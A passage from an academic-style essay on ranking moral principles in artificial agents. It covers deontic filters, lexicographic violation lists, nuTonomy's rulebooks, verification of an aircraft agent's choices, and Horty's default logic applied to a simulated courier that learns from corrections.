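A better repair starts with all the options and goes through the ranks from the top. At each rank, it keeps only the remaining options that every applicable principle of that rank permits. If there are none, it skips that rank. The case for this repair again rests on the example, and the repair is not part of Baum and colleagues' framework.

In the medicine example, the ban on force reduces the three options to explanation and deceit, and the ban on deceit then leaves only explanation. If every rank contains a single principle, this method gives the same result as lexicographic comparison in which each option is judged only on whether it satisfies or breaks each principle.

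The repair keeps the guarantees that made the filter attractive. If the principles in the highest applicable rank are compatible, that rank removes exactly the options that the original filter would remove. Lower ranks can remove more options but can't restore any. Verdicts also remain traceable, because each forbidden option is removed at one particular rank.

Speith had already published a similar procedure, the *hard deontic filter*, as a variation for agents with full knowledge. It also goes down the ranks, but it stops at the first rank that would leave no actions permitted. His pseudocode combines the sets with a union (∪), though his description requires an intersection (∩). With a union, the ban on deceit, which permits explanation and force, would bring force back into the permitted set.

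The set of permitted actions can depend on whether the procedure stops at a principle that would rule out every remaining action or skips it. Suppose a doctor has ordered the robot to make sure that the patient swallows the medicine at once, which only force can achieve. The duty to carry out this order ranks between the ban on force and the ban on deceit. Once the ban on force has been applied, only explanation and deceit remain, and neither would carry out the order. Speith's procedure stops there and permits both. Skipping the order and applying the ban on deceit leaves only explanation, which is the better result because an order that the robot may not carry out is no reason to permit it to lie.

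The repair still handles tied principles crudely. If the doctor's order and the ban on deceit shared a rank, only force would satisfy both. The procedure would skip the whole rank and permit deceit again, even though the robot could still obey the ban on deceit. To avoid this, the procedure would have to check which of the tied principles each option breaks, instead of accepting or skipping the whole rank.

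Going down the ranks also requires more knowledge and leaves the agent less freedom to pursue its goals. The original filter needs only the facts that determine which of the highest-ranked principles apply, while the repaired one may need facts relevant to every rank. If a designer ranks "do not wake sleeping patients" last, the robot still may not wake a patient, whatever it might achieve by doing so, unless a higher principle requires it to. Minor preferences like this may belong in the utility function instead.

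### A more permissive rule for ties

In a footnote, Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive way to treat tied principles. The filter could take the union of the principles' permitted sets instead of the intersection, so an option would be permitted if at least one of the highest-ranked applicable principles permitted it.

If the urgency principle and an unrestricted battery principle are tied in room 1, the intersection of the actions they permit is empty, but the union contains both answering and recharging, so the robot may do either. It then chooses between them according to its goals, and if recharging has the higher expected utility, it leaves the patient.

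The union is also too lenient when tied principles do not conflict. If the bans on force and deceit are tied, the ban on force permits explanation and deceit, and the ban on deceit permits explanation and force. The intersection contains only explanation, which breaks neither ban. The union contains all three options, so the robot may hold the patient down because doing so involves no deceit. Under this rule, adding a second ban to the top rank can make the robot less restricted. The union is therefore at best a fallback when the intersection is empty.

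### Can one ranking fit every case?

All these procedures use the same ranking in every world state. Baum and colleagues admit in their conclusion that the right order may depend on the context. Ross's example of the trivial promise and the serious accident suggests it does.

A designer could let the ranking vary with the facts, but would then need rules for choosing the ranking, and an inspector would have to check those rules as well as the principles. A principle's guarantee would hold only in contexts where that principle ranked first.

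Baum and colleagues say that a context-dependent order would amount to accepting *particularism*, the view that no general principles govern what people ought to do. This goes too far, because someone can hold that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, while its importance varies from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Ross as accepting general principles about prima facie duties but not about what someone ought to do overall.

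Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, defends a more radical view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He thinks that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. This is the *holism of reasons*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, illegality is usually a reason not to do an act, but it can be a reason to do it in protest against a law that interferes with private life. Being considerate is normally good, but Dancy sees no reason to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow.

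If Dancy is right, a principle against breaking the law gives the protester the wrong guidance wherever it is ranked, because in this case the illegality counts in favour of the act.

The deontic filter can represent such cases, because a principle may permit different options in different world states. Speith considers a single principle that contains the whole hierarchy. In the extreme case, that principle would be a table listing the permitted options for every world state, and it could reproduce any particularist's verdicts. But nobody could read such a table or explain a decision by pointing to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides in the debate generally agree that such an exhaustive list does not consist of moral principles, partly because it includes irrelevant details and explains nothing.

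In practice, the view therefore depends on whether the exceptions fit into a list short enough for people to write and check. Defenders of principles often respond to counterexamples by adding conditions. They might say that a promise is a reason to act if the act is not immoral, if nobody extracted the promise under duress, and so on. Dancy objects in his entry that the absence of duress is not itself a reason to keep a promise, but only allows the promise to be one. This distinction matters when a robot explains its actions, since it should not say that it kept a promise because nobody had threatened it. But a program can still reach the right verdict, because it can check for duress without treating its absence as a reason.

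A more serious worry for programmers is that the list might never end. The philosophers McKeever and Ridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, accept that context can change what counts as a reason. They argue that people can learn to judge new cases only because a finite number of considerations affect one another in regular ways. If they are right, a complete list is possible, though it may be very long. Richard Holton suggests that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, any hierarchy a programmer could write down would give a wrong answer or no answer in some cases.

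Neither view is generally accepted, but a designer can do much without choosing between them. The care robot has only two options and 34 possible tasks, so people can go through its cases and look for exceptions. They cannot do this for a robot that takes orders from strangers in the street, where a fixed hierarchy is much more likely to be applied to a case nobody foresaw.

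## The view that the least serious violation is permitted

Going down the ranks can mean skipping a whole rank, including principles that the agent could have obeyed. Another approach records which principles each option breaks, and permits any option whose violations are least serious, judged by rank.

### Violation lists

Number the ranks from the top. The *violation list* of an option o is

v(o) = (v₁(o), v₂(o), …, vₙ(o)),

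where vᵢ(o) is the number of principles of rank i that o breaks in the present world state. Lexicographic comparison reads two lists from left to right and stops at the first difference. The option with the smaller number at that point is better, so (0, 9) beats (1, 0). The permitted set contains every option that no other option beats.

In the case of the patient who refuses medicine, the ban on force ranks first. The ban on deceit and the doctor's order are tied below it, and the order can be carried out only by force.

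| Option | Ban on force (rank 1) | Ban on deceit (rank 2) | Doctor's order (rank 2) | Violation list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | kept | kept | broken | (0, 1) |
| Hide the medicine | kept | broken | broken | (0, 2) |
| Use force | broken | kept | kept | (1, 0) |

The robot may only explain. The repaired filter skipped the second rank in this case, so it also permitted deceit. Skipping ranks and comparing lists can give different verdicts only when two or more principles share a rank.

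In room 1, if urgency ranks above the battery principle, answering has the list (0, 1) and recharging has (1, 0), so answering is the only permitted option. If the two principles are tied, both options have the list (1) and the robot may do either, whereas the original filter left it with no permitted option. Because the entries are whole numbers, there is always an option that no other beats, even when there are infinitely many options.

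### Counting and inclusion

If options are compared by the number of breaches at each rank, two breaches at one rank are worse than one. Suppose p, q and r are tied, option x breaks p, and option y breaks q and r. Counting permits only x. The alternative is to compare by *inclusion*: x is better than y only if y breaks everything that x breaks and something else. Here each option breaks a principle that the other does not, so neither is better and the agent may take either. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines both comparisons for whole plans, using the principles that each plan satisfies, which gives the same results.

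The result of counting depends on how the designer divides up the principles. If the designer merges q and r into one principle, x and y have one breach each and counting permits both. A hospital can also change a verdict by replacing "do not hurt people" with separate bans on hurting patients and hurting staff. Inclusion does not require every breach at a rank to weigh the same, which is an advantage if the designers ranked the principles equally only because they could not agree which mattered more.

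A drawback of inclusion is that it often leaves the choice open. In the switch case, suppose there is a separate principle against each person's death. Diverting the trolley breaks one principle and doing nothing breaks five, so counting permits only diverting. Inclusion permits both, because the person on the side track is not one of the five. It would still permit both if there were five hundred people on the main track.

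Inclusion can also prevent lower principles from breaking a tie. Suppose the robot has made two equally ranked promises to visit different patients at three o'clock, and can keep only one. Visiting the first patient would wake a sleeping person, which a lower principle forbids. Counting violations at each rank gives the lists (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the robot must visit the second patient. By inclusion, the two options break different promises, so the comparison stops at the first rank and the robot may wake the sleeper. This seems wrong if the promises are equally important.

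Counting never permits an option that inclusion forbids, because an option that breaks only some of the principles another breaks also breaks fewer principles. A designer can therefore run both. If only counting forbids an option, the prohibition depends on how many principles each option breaks, and somebody should check whether it makes sense to count the principles that way.

### Checking an aircraft's choice in advance

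If a machine may break its principles, people will want assurance that it does so only when the alternatives are no better. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried to provide this assurance for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The aircraft's control agent normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no plan, or its plan isn't working, it requests alternatives from a route planner, which lists the ethical concerns each one might breach. The agent then selects the plan with the least serious breaches. The ordering is in effect lexicographic counting, although an error in the printed definition makes one clause compare a plan with itself.

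The researchers tested the agent on three emergencies, which they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. They wrote the planner's answers by hand. Higher numbers in the table mean more serious concerns.

| Emergency | Plans and the concerns they put at risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left: own aircraft (1), runway lights (2). Turn right: own aircraft (1), a person (3). Go straight on: a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
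| Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has failed | Turn left: the rule to turn right (2). Return to base: collision with an aircraft (4). Emergency landing: the 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) | Turn left, and return to base when that fails |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Empty road: the 500-foot rule (2), critical infrastructure (4). Field with power lines: the same two, plus own aircraft (1) and objects on the ground (3). Field with people: the 500-foot rule (2), people (5) | Land on the road |

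Dennis and colleagues then used *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and tests whether a formula holds in all of them. They applied it to the head-on approach, letting the other aircraft appear or vanish at any time and each plan succeed or fail. They verified four properties, each in 21 to 25 seconds and over 54 states. Together, the properties imply that if the chosen plan breaches a concern, every untried plan breaches one at least as serious.

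These four properties do not quite prove that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses an emergency landing instead of returning to base. All four properties still hold, because returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, but the landing is worse because it adds two breaches. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind would establish that the agent takes the most ethical option. In the later article *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues report that they can verify that their agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof would therefore remain valid even if the aircraft landed on people because the planner had wrongly reported that a road was empty.

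Nallur objects that this method assumes a single context, known in advance, and a single applicable plan. The objection about context applies to the earlier version, whose designers admit they assumed the aircraft would be in one known context at a time. But the method does not assume a single plan, since the agent on the runway chooses between three.

Proving that a program follows a ranking also doesn't show that the ranking is right. Dennis and Fisher (2024) treat these as separate checks in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. As an example of the first, they describe a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger and uses Asimov's laws to rank its possible tasks. A model checker tried every combination of preferences between two or three tasks and confirmed that whenever the robot broke the third law, every other task would have broken the first or second.

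For the second, they recommend testing particular situations, because people can approve a set of rules without seeing what follows from them. They had modelled a house that should evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. The house must switch on the lights so that people can see to leave. The model assigned a utility of −1 to the lights, because they use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. The house's actions had to satisfy the principle of double effect, which forbids a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Since the lights had negative utility and were a means to safety, the house did not evacuate anyone.

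An agent that ranked safety above electricity would have switched on the lights, but mistakes in a ranking can be just as easy to miss. The aircraft's designers begin with a general list on which damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property. In the runway example, they reverse this order and rank the runway lights above the aircraft. The reversal may be deliberate, and it doesn't affect the choice. But proving that the agent follows the runway ranking doesn't show which order is correct.

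### What to put in the ranking

Some principles concern a whole course of action, such as a rule that in cold weather a robot must close an outside door immediately after opening it. Grandi and colleagues call principles "values" and write them in a temporal logic with operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound an air horn. The first value is never to do anything dangerous, the second is never to annoy anyone, and the goals of arriving and of arriving without delay come last. Asking causes a delay, so its list is (0, 0, 1). The horn causes annoyance, so its list is (0, 1, 0), and the robot therefore asks. Near the operating theatre the horn is also dangerous, so its list becomes (1, 1, 0).

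They find that comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, because the program works out what each plan does and checks every value once. Deciding whether a better plan exists within a given length is PSPACE-complete, like the utilitarian check on plans, and so is deciding whether some plan satisfies all the values at once. The hard part is therefore the search for alternatives, which the ranking does not shorten. An agent with little time will have to settle for the least serious violation among the plans it has found, as the aircraft does with the three plans from its planner.

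The ranked items can also be whole tests of right action. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a *theory of the good* to classify actions and values as moral or immoral. Their *theory of the right* consists of ranked principles for reconciling those verdicts with what the agent wants and can do. For example, a starving orphan's theft of an apple is bad under the theory of the good but may still be acceptable under the theory of the right.

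In their main example, a man hides in someone's house from a pursuer who means to kill him. The pursuer asks the host where the man is and threatens to kill the host as well. The host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. Three principles apply, in this order:

1. Satisfy double effect.
2. Avoid an action that any moral rule forbids.
3. Do an action that some moral rule or desire supports.

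By their assessment, refusing satisfies all three principles, so its list is (0, 0, 0). Telling the truth violates the second, since it helps the murderer, so its list is (0, 1, 0). Lying violates the first two, so its list is (1, 1, 0). The host should therefore refuse. If only the first principle counted, telling the truth would be as good as refusing, and the host would be permitted to betray the man. Cointe and colleagues call such a tie a dilemma, although the host still has permitted options.

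Their program applies only part of this comparison. It finds the highest principle that any action passes and returns every action that passes it, without using lower principles to break ties. They test it on Robin Hood, who has 11 possible actions and six ranked principles. He wants to court Marian and steal from the rich, but his moral rule favours generosity to the poor. No action passes his first principle, and only giving to Paul, the one poor person he knows of, passes the second. Because only one action is left, the full comparison would give the same result. In the case of the hidden man, the program's method would permit the host to tell the truth.

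The program can also judge other agents. Robin condemns Little John for giving to Peter, but approves once he substitutes Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. This helps separate a mistake about the facts from a disagreement about morality.

Ranking whole theories instead of simple rules leaves the lower-ranked principles with little effect, because a complete theory settles almost every choice. If act utilitarianism came first, for example, the principles below it would only break ties between options with exactly the same total utility.

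### Degrees of violation and incomplete rankings

The aircraft's agent records only whether a plan breaches a concern. In the switch case, if the only principle is that nobody may die, diverting the trolley and doing nothing each breach it once, so five deaths count the same as one. Grandi and colleagues list the same weakness in their own system, which poorly handles values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees.

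In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy avoid this problem by making each rule a measurement. A rule r assigns a number r(x) ≥ 0 to every possible course of events x, and zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, r(x) could be 1 if the car ever exceeds 45 km/h and 0 otherwise. But if the car had to exceed the limit briefly to avoid danger, slowing down again would not lower r(x), so it is better to measure how long the car stays above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies.

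A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules uncompared. One course of events, x, is at least as good as another, y, if for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If the ranking is complete and has no ties, this is lexicographic comparison.

Suppose an obstacle blocks a car's lane. Path a stops behind it, path b stays in the lane but passes too close to it, and paths c and d cross the lane boundary to keep a safe distance. Path d is longer than c. The top rule is not to get stuck. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance come next, neither ranked above the other, and path length comes last. Path a is worse than the others and d is worse than c, but neither b nor c is better than the other, so the car may take either. If the engineers later rank distance above lane keeping, the car must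 take c, and if they rank lane keeping above distance, it must take b.

The aircraft's designers had noted that this kind of gap could arise when an aircraft was in two contexts at once, since a concern from one might not be ranked against a concern from the other. Their agent had no way of choosing in that case. Censi and colleagues treat gaps as useful. They prove that adding a priority, merging tied rules in a suitable way or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses an existing preference. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave manufacturers to settle the rest. They think nationwide or global rules made after public debate, rather than engineers, should decide priorities concerning safety and liability.

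Ties still require a judgement about size. Where two rules share a rank, the rulebook can compare them separately, much as inclusion does, or add them together with weights. In one test, a car must change lanes near a junction, and the tied rules discourage late lane changes and sharp turns. The planned path depends on the weight the engineers give to turning, which the ranking does not determine.

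Another test makes a collision unavoidable. In the planning software's input, two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s and can slow by at most 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 12.9 metres to stop. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits the vehicle there more slowly. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's fault as more serious than collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle that is driving the wrong way, at a higher speed.

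nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. These would include rare cases such as not scaring farm animals.

### Is the least bad option permitted?

The unavoidable collision is the best argument for this approach. A car that is about to crash has no harmless option and no time to ask anyone, but it can still crash at a lower speed. A method that only reported that every path was forbidden would be useless in this situation. Censi and colleagues therefore rank paths from better to worse without classifying any as forbidden.

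Violation lists also leave a record for assigning blame. If someone lies when the only alternative is murder, the lie is still listed, but as a much less serious violation than the murder would have been. An investigator can compare the chosen option with the others to see whether the agent could have done better.

None of this shows that the chosen option is *permitted*. Suppose a kidnapper orders a captive to kill one of two hostages and says he will kill both if the captive refuses. If one principle requires that the first hostage not die and another requires that the second not die, killing one hostage breaks one principle and refusing breaks two. Counting violations therefore implies that the captive may kill either hostage but may not refuse. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences, will reject this, because minimizing the number of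 violations can permit such a killing.

The designers of the aircraft's agent say it performs an unethical action only when its other options are even less ethical. They do not describe its choices as permitted.

One reply is that the example depends on how the principles are written. Dennis and Fisher define a principle as making it unethical to "allow or cause" a bad state, so refusing counts as a breach if the hostages then die. If the ban covered only the agent's own acts, refusing would break nothing at the top rank, and the captive would not be permitted to kill anyone, however many hostages the kidnapper threatened. A ban that is alone at the top rank is therefore absolute as long as the agent always has some way to comply, such as doing nothing. The reply fails for agents that lack such an option, including a car moving at 9.5 m/s.

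A better reply is to judge separately whether an option is the least bad and whether it is permitted. The designer marks certain ranks as absolute, and the machine still takes the option with the smallest list. If that list has only zeros at the marked ranks, the option is permitted. Otherwise it is forbidden but least bad. The car steers the same way under either label, but the label affects what happens afterwards. A forbidden choice could trigger a report, an investigation into how the machine got into that position, or compensation. For example, the robot that promised two patients a visit at the same time owes one of them an apology, and its operators should find out why it made both promises.

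This answers most of the objection, but anyone who accepts it concedes the main point. Lexicographic comparison is then a method for deciding what to do, and the permitted set can be empty again.

### A small breach of a high principle

Strict ranking has a harder problem when breaches differ greatly in size. Suppose the car follows the rulebook that ranks collisions for which it is at fault above collisions that others cause. It can either nudge a parked van at 1 km/h, which would be its own fault, or stay where it is and let another driver hit it at 50 km/h. If speed measures the violation, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 50), so the car must accept the serious crash to avoid scratching the van. Measuring the breaches doesn't help, because any amount at the top rank outweighs every amount below it.

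Putting harm to people at the top would correct this case. But if the rule measures kinetic energy exactly, two dangerous paths will almost never score the same. A difference too small to injure anyone would then decide between them, and the lower rules would have no influence. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem for distance from obstacles with a rule that measures only the shortfall from a set minimum, so all paths that keep at least that distance tie at zero.

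A designer might instead treat small differences as ties, but this can leave the agent with nothing to do. Suppose differences of less than 10 at the top rank count as ties, and three options have these lists:

| Option | List |
|---|---|
| x | (0, 3) |
| y | (6, 2) |
| z | (12, 1) |

Option y beats x because they tie on the highest-ranked principle and y is better further down the ranking. For the same reason, z beats y. But x beats z, because a difference of 12 is too large to ignore. Every option loses to another, so the permitted set is empty. Grouping values into fixed bands avoids this cycle. If 0 to 9 counts as one level and 10 to 19 as the next, y is the best option. But the boundary is arbitrary, since it puts 9 and 10 on different levels.

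The remaining possibility is to split each principle by seriousness and rank the parts separately. Serious crashes of any kind could come first, followed by minor crashes that are the car's fault, and then minor crashes that others cause. The car would then nudge the van. This gives sensible verdicts as long as people can compare the parts, but it makes the ranking longer and harder to check. Splitting each of the estimated 200 driving rules into a serious and a minor version would leave the regulator with 400 to rank.

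## The view that obligations come from ranked reasons

A violation list records every principle that an option breaks, including those outweighed by something more important. But if someone misses lunch with a friend to pull a child out of a river, hardly anyone would say that he was still obliged to go to the lunch, even though he had a reason to. The philosopher John Horty has built a theory on this distinction between reasons and obligations. Facts give an agent reasons, stronger reasons defeat weaker ones, and only undefeated reasons create obligations. The permitted set then contains every option that conforms to those obligations.

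### A courier at a bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* applies Horty's theory to a simulated courier that must carry a package across a narrow bridge from the northern shore of a river to the southern shore as fast as possible. The world is a grid, and at each step the courier can move up, down, left or right, stay idle, or pull someone out of a neighbouring water square. People wander at random and sometimes fall off the bridge. If the courier enters a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the courier helps.

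The courier has two default rules:

- The waiting rule: if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- The rescue rule: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

In the hard case, one person is drowning while another stands on the bridge and blocks the only way to reach the drowning person. The courier cannot both wait and rescue. Its designers leave open what is morally right here and ask only that the courier act on good reasons. In their example, the rescue rule is stronger.

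### From rules to obligations

In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty defines a default theory as a triple ⟨W, D, <⟩. W contains the known facts, including which actions the agent cannot perform together. D contains the default rules, each with a premise and a conclusion. The ordering < ranks the rules by strength, so δ < δ′ means that δ′ is stronger than δ. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

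A *scenario* is any set of rules taken from D. To test a scenario S, the reasoner assumes the facts in W and the conclusions of all the rules in S, and then classifies every rule in D:

- A rule is *triggered* if these assumptions imply its premise.
- It is *conflicted* if they imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if some stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that, together with W, implies the opposite of its own.
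- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A *proper scenario* is a set of rules equal to its own binding rules:

S = Binding(S).

A reasoner who adopts a proper scenario has no cause to drop any rule in it or to add another.

Two rules give four scenarios to test. In the hard case, W contains the facts that one person is on the bridge, that another is drowning, and that the courier cannot both wait and rescue.

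| Scenario | Binding rules if rescue ranks first | Binding rules if there is no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Rescue | Waiting and rescue |
| Waiting | None | Waiting (proper) |
| Rescue | Rescue (proper) | Rescue (proper) |
| Waiting and rescue | None | None |

If rescue ranks first, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule. The only proper scenario then contains only the rescue rule, so the courier must rescue the drowning person. Without a ranking, neither rule defeats the other, and each forms a proper scenario alone. If the two duties don't clash, perhaps because the person is within reach of the shore, the only proper scenario contains both rules, with or without a ranking.

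Horty's lecture slides leave W out of the definition of defeat. Waiting and rescuing are logically consistent and clash only because of where the two people are, so under that definition the rescue rule would not defeat the waiting rule. The courier's designers avoid this by including W in the test.

The definition needs another condition when rules can trigger one another. The rule "if A, then A" supports itself, since assuming its conclusion satisfies its premise. Horty calls a set that equals its own binding rules *stable*, and he requires a proper scenario to be both stable and built up from the facts. The courier's rules all lead from a fact to an action, so none can trigger another and the simpler definition is enough. Richer theories may have no proper scenario.

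The theory can also guide an agent that has already done something wrong. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, considers three rules: do not break your promise, apologise if you do, and be ashamed if you do not apologise. Once the promise is broken, the first rule is no longer binding because it conflicts with the facts, and the duty to apologise becomes binding. This is the right advice, but the proper scenario now contains only the duty to apologise and does not record the broken promise, as a violation list would.

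### Two readings of "ought"

If there are two proper scenarios, it is unclear what the agent ought to do. Each one generates an *extension*, which contains everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of its rules. Horty's theory allows two readings:

- On the *conflict* reading, the agent ought to do whatever some extension contains. The unranked courier ought to wait and ought to rescue, although it cannot do both.
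- On the *disjunctive* reading, the agent ought to do only what every extension contains. The courier ought to wait or rescue, and neither one in particular.

The conflict reading describes the dilemma well but doesn't work as a filter, because no move meets both obligations. The courier's designers choose the disjunctive reading, although their definitions of the two readings appear to swap "each" and "any".

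The disjunctive reading can go wrong if all the scenarios rest on bad reasons. In one of Horty's examples, a woman's parents have half a million dollars each. She wants to put down a deposit on a yacht, but she will lose the deposit unless she inherits at least half a million. Her brother says that their father is leaving everything to him and their mother is leaving everything to the woman. Her sister says that their mother is leaving everything to the sister and their father is leaving everything to the woman. Both siblings are normally reliable. Each report gives one extension, and in both extensions the woman inherits half a million. But the reports contradict each other, and perhaps both are false, so she would be rash to pay the deposit. The same could happen with duties. If two conflicting rules both require the courier to abandon its package, then under the disjunctive reading it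 must do so, even if neither rule is a good one.

Horty also considers picking one proper scenario, which he thinks is sensible but hard to express as a rule of inference. The courier picks one at random and must then meet every obligation in it, so its goal of delivering the package quickly cannot influence which duty it follows. If it could instead make any move that fits at least one scenario, all six moves would be permitted, and a courier in a hurry would step onto the bridge every time.

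### From obligations to moves

"Rescue the drowning person" is not one of the courier's six moves. To turn it into moves, the designers assume a list of all the sequences of moves that would fulfil the obligation from the current position. The first move of each sequence is a permitted way to begin. If First(φ, ω) is the set of these first moves for obligation φ in world state ω, the permitted set is

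Perm(ω) = ⋂ First(φ, ω), taken over all the obligations φ in the chosen scenario.

In the hard case, every rescue begins with a move down onto the bridge. Waiting allows the other five moves, including walking away from the bridge. Because no move satisfies both duties, the program detects that they clash and adds "not both" to W before it looks for proper scenarios. If the program picks the rescue rule, the courier may only move down. If it picks the waiting rule, the courier may make any of the other five moves, and its ordinary goals determine which one.

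*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) replaces the duty to wait with a duty not to push people off the bridge, which describes these five moves better. It also makes the drawback of ranking rescue first more obvious, because the courier pushes one person into the river to reach another. Dargasz thinks this is arguably sound moral reasoning, but that depends heavily on what happens next. If the courier can pull both people out, most people would probably approve. If the first person drowns, the courier has exchanged one life for another, and the act fails the last condition of double effect, that the good must outweigh the bad. The ranking gives the same answer in both cases because the two rules are the same.

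Because the program looks only at first moves, it can also miss a conflict. Suppose two people are drowning on opposite sides of the bridge and the courier has time to save only one. Both rescues begin with a move down, so the program finds no conflict until the paths separate. Duties without a deadline may never be carried out. If the courier owes someone an apology, staying idle is the first move of a sequence in which it apologises later. It can therefore stay idle at every step and never apologise, while always acting within the permitted set. A designer has to exclude such sequences from the list.

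The random choice is also a problem because the published algorithm repeats it before every move. Suppose both scenarios are equally likely and the two people stay where they are. The courier steps onto the bridge the first time it picks the rescue rule. The chance that it is still waiting is 1 in 32 after five moves and 1 in 1,024 after ten. An agent meant to be neutral between the two duties therefore nearly always ends up pushing the bystander, and it may lose time first. Keeping the chosen scenario until the facts change would solve this.

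### Learning from a correction

The courier starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, who steps in when it has done something impermissible. The judge states what the courier should have done and the reason for it. The courier then makes up to two changes:

1. If it has no rule that links this reason to this obligation, it adds one.
2. It ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario it had chosen.

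Suppose the courier has not ranked its rules, picks the waiting rule, and waits while someone drowns. An observer tells it that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The courier already has the rescue rule, so it only needs to rank it above the waiting rule. The next time the two conflict, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule.

People often make this kind of criticism, and it is much easier than writing a complete ranking in advance. But the courier learns each rule only by breaking it, so its early training should take place in a simulation. Different people may also give contradictory corrections. The designers therefore planned to use an automatic judge with handwritten rules for the first trials, and Dargasz later built and tested one. Such a judge can show whether the learning works, but anyone who has already written the right rules could install them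 in the courier directly.

The second change has a flaw even if the judge is perfectly consistent. The new priority covers every rule in the chosen scenario, including rules that had nothing to do with the mistake. For example, a hospital robot might have three unranked rules: do not bump into patients, deliver medicine when it is due, and tidy untidy rooms. A patient is standing straight ahead, the medicine is due in a room on the left, and an untidy room is on the right. The robot can avoid the patient either way, so both proper scenarios contain the bumping rule, the first with the medicine rule and the second with the tidying rule. The robot picks the second and goes to tidy up. A nurse tells it that it should have delivered the medicine. The robot now ranks medicine above tidying, as she intended, but also above not bumping into patients. The next day a patient is standing in the doorway,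 and the robot pushes past him to deliver the medicine.

The nurse corrects the robot again, and it ranks the bumping rule above the medicine rule. But the algorithm never removes old priorities, so each rule now ranks above the other. When the two next conflict, each defeats the other and the only proper scenario is empty. The robot then has no obligations and may make any move, including pushing the patient over without delivering anything. The designers do not discuss this case, but it follows from their update rule. The simplest repair is to rank the corrected rule above only those rules in the scenario that conflict with it.

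### Rules about other rules

In Ross's example, helping at a serious accident should outweigh a trivial promise, but doing a small favour should not, so a fixed ranking of keeping promises and helping gets one of the cases wrong. Horty's theory can handle both cases because its default rules can have priorities as their conclusions. One rule could state that keeping promises normally ranks above helping, and another that helping ranks higher if the promise is trivial and the accident serious. These two rules conflict in the accident case, so a third must rank the second above the first. Somebody still has to write all three rules, but the reason for each priority is explicit and people can dispute it.

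Rules can also *exclude* other rules, which prevents those rules from being triggered. Horty adapts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. This promise excludes the concern about public education, but doesn't itself count for or against the school. The only remaining reason is the good education, so Colin should choose the school.

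Horty now thinks that excluding a reason is not always the same as giving it a very low weight, although some philosophers equate the two and he once built a formal theory along those lines. Suppose a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain. But if the colonel had pushed the major's order below some threshold of importance, the captain's order would have fallen below it too, because it ranks lower still. The threshold gives the right result in other cases. If an expert declares one mathematician too unreliable to trust, nobody should rely on a mathematician who is even less reliable. A programmer therefore has to decide in each case whether excluding a rule also excludes the weaker ones.

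Horty also uses these devices to answer Dancy's particularism in his article *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him. In one of Dancy's examples it is no reason, because the lender stole the book from the library. A default theory can reproduce this case with two rules, where the duty to return stolen books to the library defeats the duty to return borrowed books to the lender. Parent agrees that reasons can change with the context even in a system made entirely of principles. This doesn't settle whether a finite list of rules could cover every case.

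### Commands that trigger other commands

Ranking becomes harder when obeying one command triggers another. The logician Jörg Hansen posed a puzzle about this, usually told as a story about a party. A guest has received three commands, listed here from the most important to the least:

1. His mother: if you drink, don't drive.
2. His best friend: if you go to the party, drive.
3. An acquaintance: if you go to the party, have a drink with me.

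The guest is going to the party. He can obey any two of the commands but not all three.

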